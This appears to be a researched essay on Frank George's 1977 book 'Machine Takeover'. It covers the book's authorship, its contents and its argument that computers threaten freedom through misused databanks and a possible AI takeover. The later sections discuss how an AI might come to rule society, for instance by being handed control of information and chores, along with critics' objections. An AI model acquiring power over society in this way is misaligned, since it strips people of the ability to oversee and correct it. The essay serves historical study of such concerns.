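# Frank George's "Machine Takeover" (1977): authorship, contents and argument

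## Who wrote "Machine Takeover", and is it an edited collection?

*Machine Takeover: The Growing Threat to Human Freedom in a Computer-Controlled Society* is a 1977 book by Frank Honywill George (1921–1997), a British psychologist who became professor of cybernetics at Brunel University. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. Will (1978) reviewed the book for *American Scientist* and found two main subjects in it. One is the danger from databanks, the 1970s word for large computer stores of records, often about people. The other is what would happen if artificial intelligence took over the world.

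George wrote all of *Machine Takeover* himself, so it is not an edited collection. He did co-edit an earlier book with J. D. Humphries, *The Robots Are Coming* (1974), which came from a different publisher and has a foreword by Isaac Asimov.

### The evidence for a single author

The library catalogues all name Frank George as the author of *Machine Takeover* (1977). Texas A&M University's record lists him as the main author, with no one else. The records at the University of Southern Indiana and in EconBiz, a German database of economics literature, have "by Frank George" after the title. That phrase is better evidence than the "main author" label because cataloguers normally copy it from the book's title page, whereas the label reflects their own decision about how to file the book.

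The agreement among library records is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because libraries copy records from each other. Open Library's entry, for example, began as an import of an existing catalogue file. Half a dozen matching records could all go back to one librarian with one copy of the book. However, evidence from outside the libraries supports the same conclusion.

Elsevier, which bought Pergamon in the early 1990s, sells the book as an e-book. Its product page lists Frank George under "Authors", gives no editor, and shows ten chapter titles without names. The e-book record at Mexico City's Metropolitan Autonomous University lists the same ten titles, also without names. An edited collection would normally name the contributor of each chapter. The missing names aren't proof on their own, since sales pages and catalogues leave out many details, but they are consistent with the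 other evidence.

Will's review is probably the best evidence because, unlike a cataloguer, a reviewer is supposed to read the book. The review's heading names only Frank George, and Will treats the argument as one man's throughout and complains about his pessimism. Will does mention other people's words in the book, but as quotations from the literature, which George had read widely and set alongside his own opinions.

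Texas A&M's catalogue, at least, doesn't routinely leave out a second author or editor, since its record of *The Robots Are Coming* lists Humphries under "Other Authors".

Nothing suggests a second author except possibly the word "we" in the preface, and academics who write alone often use "we". The preface, quoted in a fuller version of the Mexican university's record, introduces a danger "we call 'information pollution'".

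One e-book shop also lists the book with the biography of a different Frank George. The library records show that this is a mistake, since they identify the author as Frank Honywill George, born in 1921.

### Pergamon's edition and the later e-book

Pergamon published the book in Oxford and New York (its American office was in Elmsford, north of the city) as part of the "Pergamon International Library of Science, Technology, Engineering, and Social Studies". The book has 14 preliminary pages ("xiv" in catalogues) and 193 numbered ones. The bibliography is on pages 186 and 187, and the book has separate indexes of names and subjects.

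Pergamon issued the book in hardback and paperback. The Malaysian defence ministry library's record lists the ISBNs as 0-08-021229-8 for the hardback and 0-08-021228-X for the paperback. The heading of Will's review lists the American prices as $13 for the hardback and $6.50 for the paperback.

The e-book has its own ISBN, 978-1-4831-8803-4. Elsevier dates it 1 January 1977, which is almost certainly too early for an electronic version. Open Library lists a 2014 Elsevier edition, and that date is much more likely. Elsevier also gives 208 pages, while Will's review gives 193, but the difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone added material. The Mexican university's record lists the e-book as xiv plus 193 pages, the same as the printed book, which makes 207 with the preliminary pages included.

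### Frank George

The fullest account of George's life is *Frank George* (Elstob, 1998), an appreciation written for the journal *Kybernetes*. Michael Elstob met George in 1969, worked on one of his research projects the following year and joined his department as a lecturer in 1972. He was a friend writing just after George's death, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but he was well placed to know George's career.

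George was born on 2 May 1921. He flew fighters for the Royal Air Force in the Second World War, then trained other pilots. He came to Cambridge late, in 1946, and took a double first in mathematics and moral sciences (Cambridge's name for a course centred on philosophy). While still a student, he read *Cybernetics* (1948), in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener introduced the new science of that name, and by Elstob's account the book changed his life.

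George's first academic job was at Bristol University, in a joint department of philosophy and psychology. He stayed for 15 years, with spells as a visiting professor at McGill, Princeton and Stanford. In 1964 he left to run Educational and Scientific Developments, a company that applied cybernetic ideas to training and learning in industry and schools.

George's move to Brunel came out of a plan for an "Institute of Cybernetics". The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer had promoted the idea, and Tony Benn, then Minister of Technology, backed it in 1968. Beer was working for the International Publishing Corporation, which helped pay for the institute. George became its head and held a full-time chair, while the cyberneticist Gordon Pask held a part-time one. Within a few years the institute had become a university department that taught only postgraduates. When *Machine Takeover* came out,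 George was running this department, which was devoted to the science of control.

The department lost its independence in the early 1980s, when university cuts made it part of electrical engineering. George, by then over 60, left to write and edit journals full time. He died on 10 September 1997. Two years later the World Organisation of Systems and Cybernetics dedicated its congress at Brunel to his memory. The conference report, *Eleventh International Congress of Cybernetics and Systems*, describes him as the university's first professor of cybernetics.

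George's best-known book is *The Brain as a Computer*, which Elstob dates to 1962, though Texas A&M's record gives 1961. In it he argued that building cybernetic models could greatly improve the understanding of complex human behaviour. Elstob says that, despite the book's title, George's training in philosophy made him wary of treating minds or human societies as literally logical or computational.

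George also held that artificial intelligence was properly a part of cybernetics and shouldn't become a separate field. Elsevier's description of *Machine Takeover* places artificial intelligence in the part of the book about cybernetics, which fits his view, though it may look odd today.

### Cybernetics and databanks

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for "steersman". A steersman sees that the boat has drifted off course, turns the rudder, then looks again and corrects again. A thermostat similarly measures the temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heater on or off, and measures the result. Engineers call both of these closed loops, meaning that information about what has just happened feeds back into what happens next.

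George (1969), in *Cybernetics*, gave his own definition in an article for managers, which he signed as director of the Brunel institute. He wrote that the word "cybernetics" applies to "any sort of closed-loop system, which is adaptive". Adaptive roughly means that the system changes its behaviour as its circumstances change. The system need not be a machine. A company that tracks its sales and adjusts its prices would count, and so might a government that collects statistics and changes its policies in response. In the same article, George called cybernetics the science of management and, in some senses, the science of science.

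This breadth was much of the appeal. Bernard Scott took his degree at Brunel in 1968, then enrolled there as a postgraduate in cybernetics. In *A life in cybernetics*, Scott (2022) recalls grasping the subject through the aphorism that physics is about matter and energy, while cybernetics is about control and communication. He names George among the people from whom he learned how cyberneticists use models and analogies, which let them apply an idea about, say, an electrical circuit to a nervous system or a firm.

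The nearest current word to "databank" is "database", and Will uses the two almost interchangeably. But in the 1970s "databank" usually suggested a worry about who held the records and who else could get at them. A 1974 article in the magazine *Computers and People*, for example, put the number of computerised personal registers in Sweden at about 50,000, some publicly held and some privately. Private operators could readily get personal information from the public computers and store it in their own databanks under strict secrecy.

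As an example of what could go wrong, the article describes a hostile power with a computerised list of Swedish military specialists who have recently retired and divorced and are struggling with heavy maintenance payments. Each of those facts could sit in a separate file without doing much harm, but together they identify people who know secrets and need money. The article's main concern was therefore the plans to link many of the registers in a single system. Sweden already had a new law on the subject by then, which the article attributed to popular demand. Will's summary of *Machine Takeover* describes a similar danger, that large databases with poor security make blackmail possible.

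### "The Robots Are Coming" and "Science Fact"

George did co-edit another book, *The Robots Are Coming*, which came out in 1974, three years before *Machine Takeover*. NCC Publications, the publishing arm of Britain's National Computing Centre, issued it from Manchester in a series called "Computers and People". It is an illustrated book of 186 pages, with a bibliography on pages 179 to 182, and it cost £3.80. Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer known for his robot stories, wrote the foreword. The catalogues give only the other editor's name, John D. Humphries.

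The most detailed description is the record that CAVAL, an Australian library consortium, holds. Its title line reads "edited by F.H. George, J.D. Humphries", followed by the credit for Asimov. The record also has no main author at all. George and Humphries both appear as additional names, which is how cataloguers usually handle a collection, since no one person is responsible for the text. A Slovak library's record goes further and marks each of the two men as "Editor". (It also gives London as the place of publication, where the other records have Manchester.)

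One catalogue seems to contradict this. The public page at Universiti Teknologi MARA, in Malaysia, lists George as main author and Humphries as "joint author", which would mean they wrote the book together. But the full record behind that page has the same title line as the Australian one, including "edited by". A cataloguer attached the "joint author" label to Humphries's name as a separate entry. Where the two conflict, the title line should take precedence because it normally comes from the title page, which is also why "by Frank George" is good evidence for *Machine Takeover*.

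None of these records lists the contents of *The Robots Are Coming* or names any contributor besides the two editors and Asimov, and searches elsewhere found no chapter list either. "Edited by" strongly suggests that other people wrote at least some of the book, but these sources don't show who they were or how much George and Humphries wrote themselves.

The two books also have different Library of Congress classes. *The Robots Are Coming* is in Q335, for artificial intelligence, and *Machine Takeover* is in QA76.9.C66, for computers and civilisation.

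George edited at least one more book, *Science Fact*, which also came out in 1977. He published *Cybernetics and the Environment* and *Precision, Language and Logic* that year too. Elstob credits him with more than 50 books in all, so publishing four in a year, including *Machine Takeover*, was perhaps less unusual for him than for most professors.

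## What do the book's four parts and ten chapters contain?

According to Elsevier's description, *Machine Takeover* covers, in order, automated information processing, its social effects, cybernetics and artificial intelligence, and the consequences of modern science. Each subject roughly corresponds to one of the book's four parts.

The ten chapters are much harder to describe, because the publisher, booksellers and library catalogues list their titles without summarising them, and Will's review doesn't mention any chapter by name or number. Titles such as "Where the Rot Sets In" and "Sophisticated Monsters" reveal little about the contents. The table below gives the titles, order and approximate lengths, which is all the firm information there is about individual chapters.

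| Part or chapter | First page | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| **Part I. Information and Data Processing** | 1 | 31 |
| 1. Quick Step from the Abacus | 4 | 14 |
| 2. Data Processing in Many Worlds | 18 | 14 |
| **Part II. Information Science: How the Story Starts** | 32 | 59 |
| 3. Where the Rot Sets In | 35 | 18 |
| 4. The Explosive State | 53 | 18 |
| 5. The Power Game | 71 | 20 |
| **Part III. The Science of Cybernetics** | 91 | 48 |
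| 6. The Intelligence Factory | 93 | 21 |
| 7. Sophisticated Monsters | 114 | 25 |
| **Part IV. The Consequences of Modern Science** | 139 | 47 |
| 8. Emotional and Aesthetic Man | 143 | 12 |
| 9. Final Rites | 155 | 18 |
| 10. The Golden Road | 173 | 13 |

### How the page numbers were worked out

The page numbers in the table are calculated by subtracting 15 from those in the German bookseller Lehmanns' contents list for George's e-book. That list counts every page of the file, including the front cover and 14 preliminary pages, which the printed numbers leave out.

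Subtracting 15 from the e-book's page numbers gives results that agree with the library catalogues. "Further Reading" is on page 201, which becomes 186, the first page of the bibliography in the University of Southern Indiana's record. The last page, 208, becomes 193, the last numbered page in the catalogues. Part I starts on page 16, which becomes page 1.

Another German bookseller, Sack, lists the same page numbers for George's e-book. Both shops probably got the list from the same file, so this isn't independent confirmation. But Sack's version numbers each chapter under its part, which settles how the chapters are grouped.

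Each chapter's length is measured from its start to the start of the next chapter or part, so it includes any blank page in between. Some lengths may be off by a page. For example, Part II seems to start on page 32, a left-hand page, while the other three parts start on right-hand pages, as is usual. Either Pergamon made an exception or the e-book's link to Part II points one page too early.

Each part also has two to four pages before its first chapter, so the chapter lengths add up to slightly less than the length of the part. A title page with a blank back would fill two pages. Part I has three and Part IV has four, so they may well have short introductions, though none of the descriptions of the book mentions any.

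### What each part covers

Elsevier's description is the only source that goes through the book in order, and it has five short sentences on the four parts. George probably didn't write it, since its opening closely paraphrases his preface and phrases like "the selection deals with" read like stock wording. Someone may have written it for the e-book, which Lehmanns dates to 18 May 2014, perhaps after reading little more than the preface and the contents list. The description is a reasonable guide to the subject of each part but poor evidence for details.

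**Part I (pages 1–31)** is about information and data processing. In the 1970s "data processing" was the usual name for the routine work that organisations gave to computers, such as payrolls and bills. According to Elsevier's description, the book starts with "information science", particularly automated systems for processing information, which is slightly confusing because George uses "Information Science" as the title of Part II. The reviewer, Will, found no mention anywhere in the book of the microprocessor, the single-chip processor that made home computers possible.

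**Part II (pages 32–90)** covers the social implications. In its description, Elsevier gives the example of "information pollution", George's name for a danger he thought far greater than physical pollution. Elsevier then mentions the use of technology to manipulate people's lives without their knowledge. It doesn't specify which part covers this, but Part II is most likely because the sentence comes just before the one on Part III.

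The danger from databanks, the first of the two subjects in Will's review, probably also belongs mostly in Part II. This is an inference from the subject matter, because Will divides George's argument in two and doesn't follow the book's four parts. Will also mentions George's discussion of the "databank" society and the "cocktail party" society, but doesn't say where in the book it appears.

**Part III (pages 91–138)** is about cybernetics and artificial intelligence. There is less doubt about its subject because it's the only part that Elsevier's description identifies by number. It therefore probably contains the main discussion of Will's second subject, the possibility that artificial intelligence takes over the world. It probably also contains the main discussion of George's suggestion, which Will reports and rejects, that all the components of an intelligent system already existed in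 principle and only needed putting together. The political result George expected from a takeover could be in Part III or Part IV.

**Part IV (pages 139–185)** is the least documented. Elsevier's sentence on it only repeats the title, "The Consequences of Modern Science", and nothing in Will's review clearly belongs to it. This is a serious gap because Part IV takes up a quarter of the book and is where a reader might expect George to propose any remedies he had. The pessimism Will complained of suggests that George offered little comfort. But the last chapter is called "The Golden Road", and it's impossible to tell without the text whether he meant that sincerely or sarcastically.

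The book's library subject headings are too broad to fill these gaps. The Malaysian defence ministry's record lists it under "Computers and civilization", "Cybernetics", and "Technology" with the subdivision "Social aspects". It has no heading for artificial intelligence, privacy or databanks. The record's date code is 25 July 1976, before the book came out, so a cataloguer may have chosen the headings from the publisher's advance material. The record's Dewey number puts the book under sociology.

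### How George divided the space

The main text runs to 185 pages. Part II is the longest part at 59 pages, nearly a third of the total. Parts I and II together take up 90 pages, almost half the book, and come before the part on cybernetics and artificial intelligence.

That part has 48 pages, about a quarter of the total, though artificial intelligence may also come up elsewhere, particularly in Part IV. Much of the book is about information and the people who use it, so the subtitle, with its "computer-controlled society", seems to describe the contents better than the title does.

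Part III, on cybernetics and artificial intelligence, has only two chapters, but they are the longest in the book. "Sophisticated Monsters" has about 25 pages and "The Intelligence Factory" about 21. The chapters in Part II average just under 19 pages, and those in Parts I and IV about 14. The shortest chapter is "Emotional and Aesthetic Man", at about 12 pages.

Pictures could distort these comparisons, but *Machine Takeover* probably has few or none. Cataloguers normally note illustrations next to the page count, and its records have no such note.

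### The preface, reading list and indexes

The book opens with a dedication, the table of contents and the preface, in that order. The contents list doesn't show who the dedication is to. Counting back from page 1, I place the start of the preface on page ix. The preliminary pages end at xiv, so the preface is at most six pages long.

The Metropolitan Autonomous University's record of George's book quotes five sentences from the preface, the longest passage of his own prose in any of the catalogue records or booksellers' pages. The sentences explain what worried him and why, but not how he arranged the book, so they don't show which chapters contain which arguments.

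A two-page reading list follows the last chapter. Most of the catalogues call it a bibliography, but George headed it "Further Reading", which usually means a selection for the reader, not a full list of the works an author used. Two pages would also be very short for a full list by someone so widely read. Will called the book a "good source book" on databases, so George probably names many of his sources in the chapters. None of the catalogues reproduces the list, so it can't be used here to work out which writers influenced him.

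The name index starts on page 189 and takes up two pages. The subject index fills the last three, from 191 to 193.

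## How does the book say computers threaten freedom, and does the argument hold?

George thought computers threatened freedom in two ways. People could use stored information to gain power over others, and artificial intelligence could one day rule society. The first argument holds up fairly well, but the second is weaker because it needs several further steps that Will's summary of the book does little to support.

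### The argument in the preface

George begins his preface by claiming that science and technology are producing a new society, which is changing "without our awareness of what these changes are or what they entail". Many unnoticed changes are harmless, so this lack of awareness isn't yet a threat, but it would mean that people might not react in time to a harmful change.

George then names the danger, "information pollution". He thought that people who concentrated on physical pollution had completely missed this "vastly greater" threat. He doesn't define the term in the passage, and nothing in his wording supports reading it as false news or too much information, as a reader today might.

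George says the threat comes from combining "human frailties of greed for power and wealth" with huge technical advances, especially in information processing. People were greedy long before they had computers, but computers let a greedy person do much more. For example, someone searching through paper files might find one neighbour with an embarrassing debt, but with the same information on a computer, they could list everyone in the country who had one.

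This is the best part of the argument, because it explains how computers could do harm without assuming that they want anything. But "pollution" is a slightly odd word for that harm, since pollution is usually a side effect of making something like paper or steel, while someone who uses records to control other people intends to control them.

George's claim that information pollution is far worse than physical pollution is harder to defend. To support it, he would need a common measure of harm, such as how many people each kind hurts and how badly. He gives none in the passage, so the comparison is only his opinion.

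George ends by saying that technology "greatly amplifies the best and also the worst features" of social and economic development, a more balanced view than the book's title suggests. He doesn't mention artificial intelligence in the passage, and the danger he describes there comes from people.

### Who would hold the power?

The clearest account of both threats comes from Peter M. Will (1978), whose review *American Scientist* reprinted in 2012. Will called George "a keen observer of current and future concerns" and recommended the book to readers well beyond computer science. He worked at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center, and IBM made much of its money from the large computers that held databanks, which might have given him a reason to play down the danger from them.

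The first threat combines large databases, poor security and what Will calls "real and potential blackmail". Blackmail takes away freedom directly, since victims obey the blackmailer to keep a secret. A databank makes the secrets easier to find. Poor security increases the number of possible blackmailers beyond the staff who run the databank to anyone who can get into it.

The second threat is that artificial intelligence "comes to pass and takes over the world". According to Will, George expected this to end in totalitarianism, a form of rule that tries to control every part of people's lives.

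The main difference is that databanks leave power with people, whether officials, employees or thieves, and other people can still stop them. Courts can punish blackmailers, and the owners of a databank can improve its security. If an AI ruled society, these remedies would be much less useful, because humans would no longer control the courts or the computers.

Will's summary leaves some doubt about what George meant by totalitarianism, since totalitarian governments have so far consisted of people. A dictator who used AI to watch the whole population would be totalitarian, but that would be an extreme case of people misusing information. The phrase "takes over the world" suggests that George meant rule by the AI itself.

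If so, the preface doesn't explain how it would happen. Greed alone explains the misuse of databanks. But greedy people normally want to keep power, so George would also need to show how they lose it to a machine. They might hand over too many decisions out of laziness, for example, or because their competitors were doing the same. Will doesn't report any such argument.

Will also mentions two of George's labels, the "databank" society and the "cocktail party" society, while discussing the first threat. He explains neither, and George's meaning isn't clear from the names alone.

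The databank argument doesn't depend on any future invention, since computerised registers already existed, in Sweden for example. But their existence doesn't show how often anyone used such records for blackmail. Will's word "real" implies that George had some actual cases, though Will doesn't describe them. The argument therefore gives good reason to think the danger existed, and much less reason to think it was greater than other dangers to society.

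### Was George too pessimistic?

Will criticizes the databank argument only for George's "consistent and deep pessimism", adding that George often writes of "the loss of our dreams". This complaint is mainly about tone and doesn't show that George's predictions are wrong.

George's own preface contains a better objection. If technology amplifies the best features of society as well as the worst, it could do more good than harm. George needs a further reason to expect the harm to outweigh the good.

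George could answer that people can benefit from an improvement without noticing it, whereas an abuse that nobody notices will probably continue. That's a fair reason to be more concerned with hidden harms than with hidden benefits. But it applies only while the harms stay hidden, and the popular demand for Sweden's law on registers suggests that people had already noticed the databanks. George was right that databanks could be dangerous, but if he thought that nobody was aware of the change, he was wrong at least about Sweden.

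### Did the parts of an intelligent machine already exist?

Will's objection to the second threat is more serious. George suggested that all the components of intelligent systems were available in principle and only needed to be integrated. Will says George "wanders off base" here, but he gives no argument of his own and refers readers to recent books by Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Boden.

George may have meant by "in principle" that researchers had working programs for each ability that makes up intelligence, and that engineers only had to connect them. Or he may have meant that nobody knew of an ability that a machine couldn't have. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it is very little help in predicting how soon an intelligent machine would arrive.

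The "only" step, integrating the parts, could be the hardest. Suppose one program plays chess and another answers questions about the weather. Connecting them doesn't produce a machine that stops playing because a storm is coming. The machine would also need the ability to determine what matters at each moment, and that ability might not be in either program.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that digital computers could never fully achieve artificial intelligence, because people understand what matters through their bodies, their needs and their situations. A computer starts with isolated facts and has to work out which are relevant, and Dreyfus thought the number of facts would soon become unmanageable.

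Dreyfus argued that a list of goals wouldn't let a computer judge relevance as people do, because people often discover what they need only when they find it. A man who falls in love, for example, didn't need that particular woman beforehand but does afterwards, and the discovery changes what matters to him. Dreyfus thought that a machine which moves between fixed, definite states couldn't reproduce this.

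If Dreyfus was right, George needed more than a way to connect existing parts. But Dreyfus's argument was about digital computers, and he didn't rule out artificial intelligence altogether. In the preface to Dreyfus's book, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as accepting that people could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were similar enough to a human being's.

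The other two writers are less useful to Will. In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1976) argued that artificial intelligence might be possible, but that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers lack compassion and wisdom. He distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement. His argument doesn't refute George's claim about components. If anything, it gives a reason to fear the result, since an AI that ruled society would make all the most important decisions.

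Weizenbaum also came close to George's point about amplification. The article *The Limits of Computation* includes a passage in which he says that computers "merely reinforced and amplified" existing pressures. But the pressure that worried George was greed, while Weizenbaum worried that people were coming to see society as purely rational and themselves as mechanical.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and psychologist at the University of Sussex, covered the subject in the last of the three books, *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977). In *Social implications of intelligent machines*, an article based on one of its chapters, Boden (1977) argued that intelligent machines would probably become much more widespread and could threaten people's idea of themselves. She also wrote that artificial intelligence, like ordinary computing, raised the familiar worries about privacy and the centralisation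 of political power. She discussed precautions that programmers could take when writing and presenting their programs. Her view was calmer than George's, but she shared several of his concerns.

All three writers thought that computers might change how people see themselves, even without a takeover. Dreyfus wrote that the risk was "subintelligent human beings" rather than super-intelligent computers. He thought that if people took the computer as their model of the mind, they might gradually become more like machines.

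Will was therefore right to question the integration claim, but only Dreyfus argues directly against it. None of this addresses George's prediction of totalitarianism, which is about what would follow if AI took over. That prediction could be correct even if George was badly wrong about how close AI was.

### The missing home computer

Will found the book "curiously dated, to contemporary American eyes" because George left out the microprocessor and the home computer. Will expected these to change society far more than databanks would. He thought a home computer and terminal could bring about "full, participative democracy if used properly", an idea he credited to others. He imagined that within five or ten years someone might write a book on how computers were increasing freedom.

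Timing may partly explain the omission. Apple, Commodore and Tandy started selling ready-made home computers in 1977, the year the book came out, so George may have written most of it before they went on sale. But some Americans saw the change coming, and so did Boden in Britain. Writing in the same year, she expected microelectronics to spread intelligent machines much more widely.

The book's argument has a gap, because cheap computers could give ordinary people some of the power that George expected only large organisations to have. For instance, a local group with its own computer could analyse a council's budget without the council's help.

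But owning a computer doesn't give people control over the records others hold about them. Someone with a machine at home could still be blackmailed over a file in a government databank. A terminal also has to be connected to another computer, which may well be collecting information about its users. Will's hope depends on people using the technology "properly", which George thought greed would prevent.

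The omission may even have made George's case for the second threat look weaker than it was. If microelectronics made intelligent machines more common, as Boden expected, any danger from them would probably grow too.

### George's outlook in 1970 and 1979

Reviewers hadn't always found George gloomy. His *Computers, Science and Society* (1970) began as eight lectures for non-specialists, on subjects that included organ replacement and automated education. A reviewer who signed as J. M. V. thought it an excellent introduction to computer science but disliked George's excursions into philosophy, economics, sociology and religion. The reviewer thought George equated human progress with the methods of the natural sciences so rigidly that it "would make even B. F. Skinner blush", a reference to the American psychologist best known for explaining behaviour through rewards and punishments.

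J. M. V. thought George had too much faith in science, while Will thought he was too pessimistic about its results. George may have changed his mind in between, but the two views are compatible, since someone can believe science is the best route to progress and still fear what greedy people will do with it. J. M. V. also objected when George left computer science for wider subjects, whereas Will praised his observations on society and objected to his claims about artificial intelligence, which was close to George's own field.

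George returned to machine takeover in *Man the Machine* (Paladin, 1979). Its cover copy is even bolder than Will's summary of the earlier book. It describes machines that can sense, perceive, think, reproduce and communicate in their own language, and predicts a social change potentially greater than the Industrial Revolution.

The copy raises both threats that Will had separated. The first is that the machines could fall into the wrong hands, and the second appears in the question "What if the machines themselves take over?" The copy also suggests how one could lead to the other. People would give machines both society's chores and the storage and control of information, and the machines would then control "two of the most crucial areas of power".

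This is the kind of intermediate step missing from Will's summary of *Machine Takeover*, but it still leaves a gap, because a machine can do a job without being able to refuse an order, and its owners could switch it off. Cover copy is also meant to sell books, and someone at Paladin may have written it. It's reasonable evidence that George still took the idea of a takeover seriously in 1979, but poor evidence of exactly what he argued, and it can't show that he had made the same argument in 1977.

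### The two men's expectations in 2026

George's worry about databanks looks well founded in 2026, when companies and governments hold far more personal records than they did in 1977 and thieves often steal them. Will was right that computers would spread to people's homes, but they haven't brought full, participative democracy, and they now supply many of the records that worried George. Capable AI now exists and runs on digital computers, which counts heavily against Dreyfus. However, this doesn't show that George was right about the components. Today's leading systems are neural networks, which learn from huge amounts of data by adjusting the connections between simple units. George knew about early versions, since his 1971 Teach Yourself textbook covers "neural nets", but researchers still had to develop methods for training very large ones, and they needed far more data and computing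 power than anyone had in 1977. When asked when a takeover would happen, Boden (2018), in *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, replied, "There's a whole lot of nonsense talked about AI". AI has become much more capable since then, but it doesn't rule any society, so George's prediction that its rule would be totalitarian remains untested.
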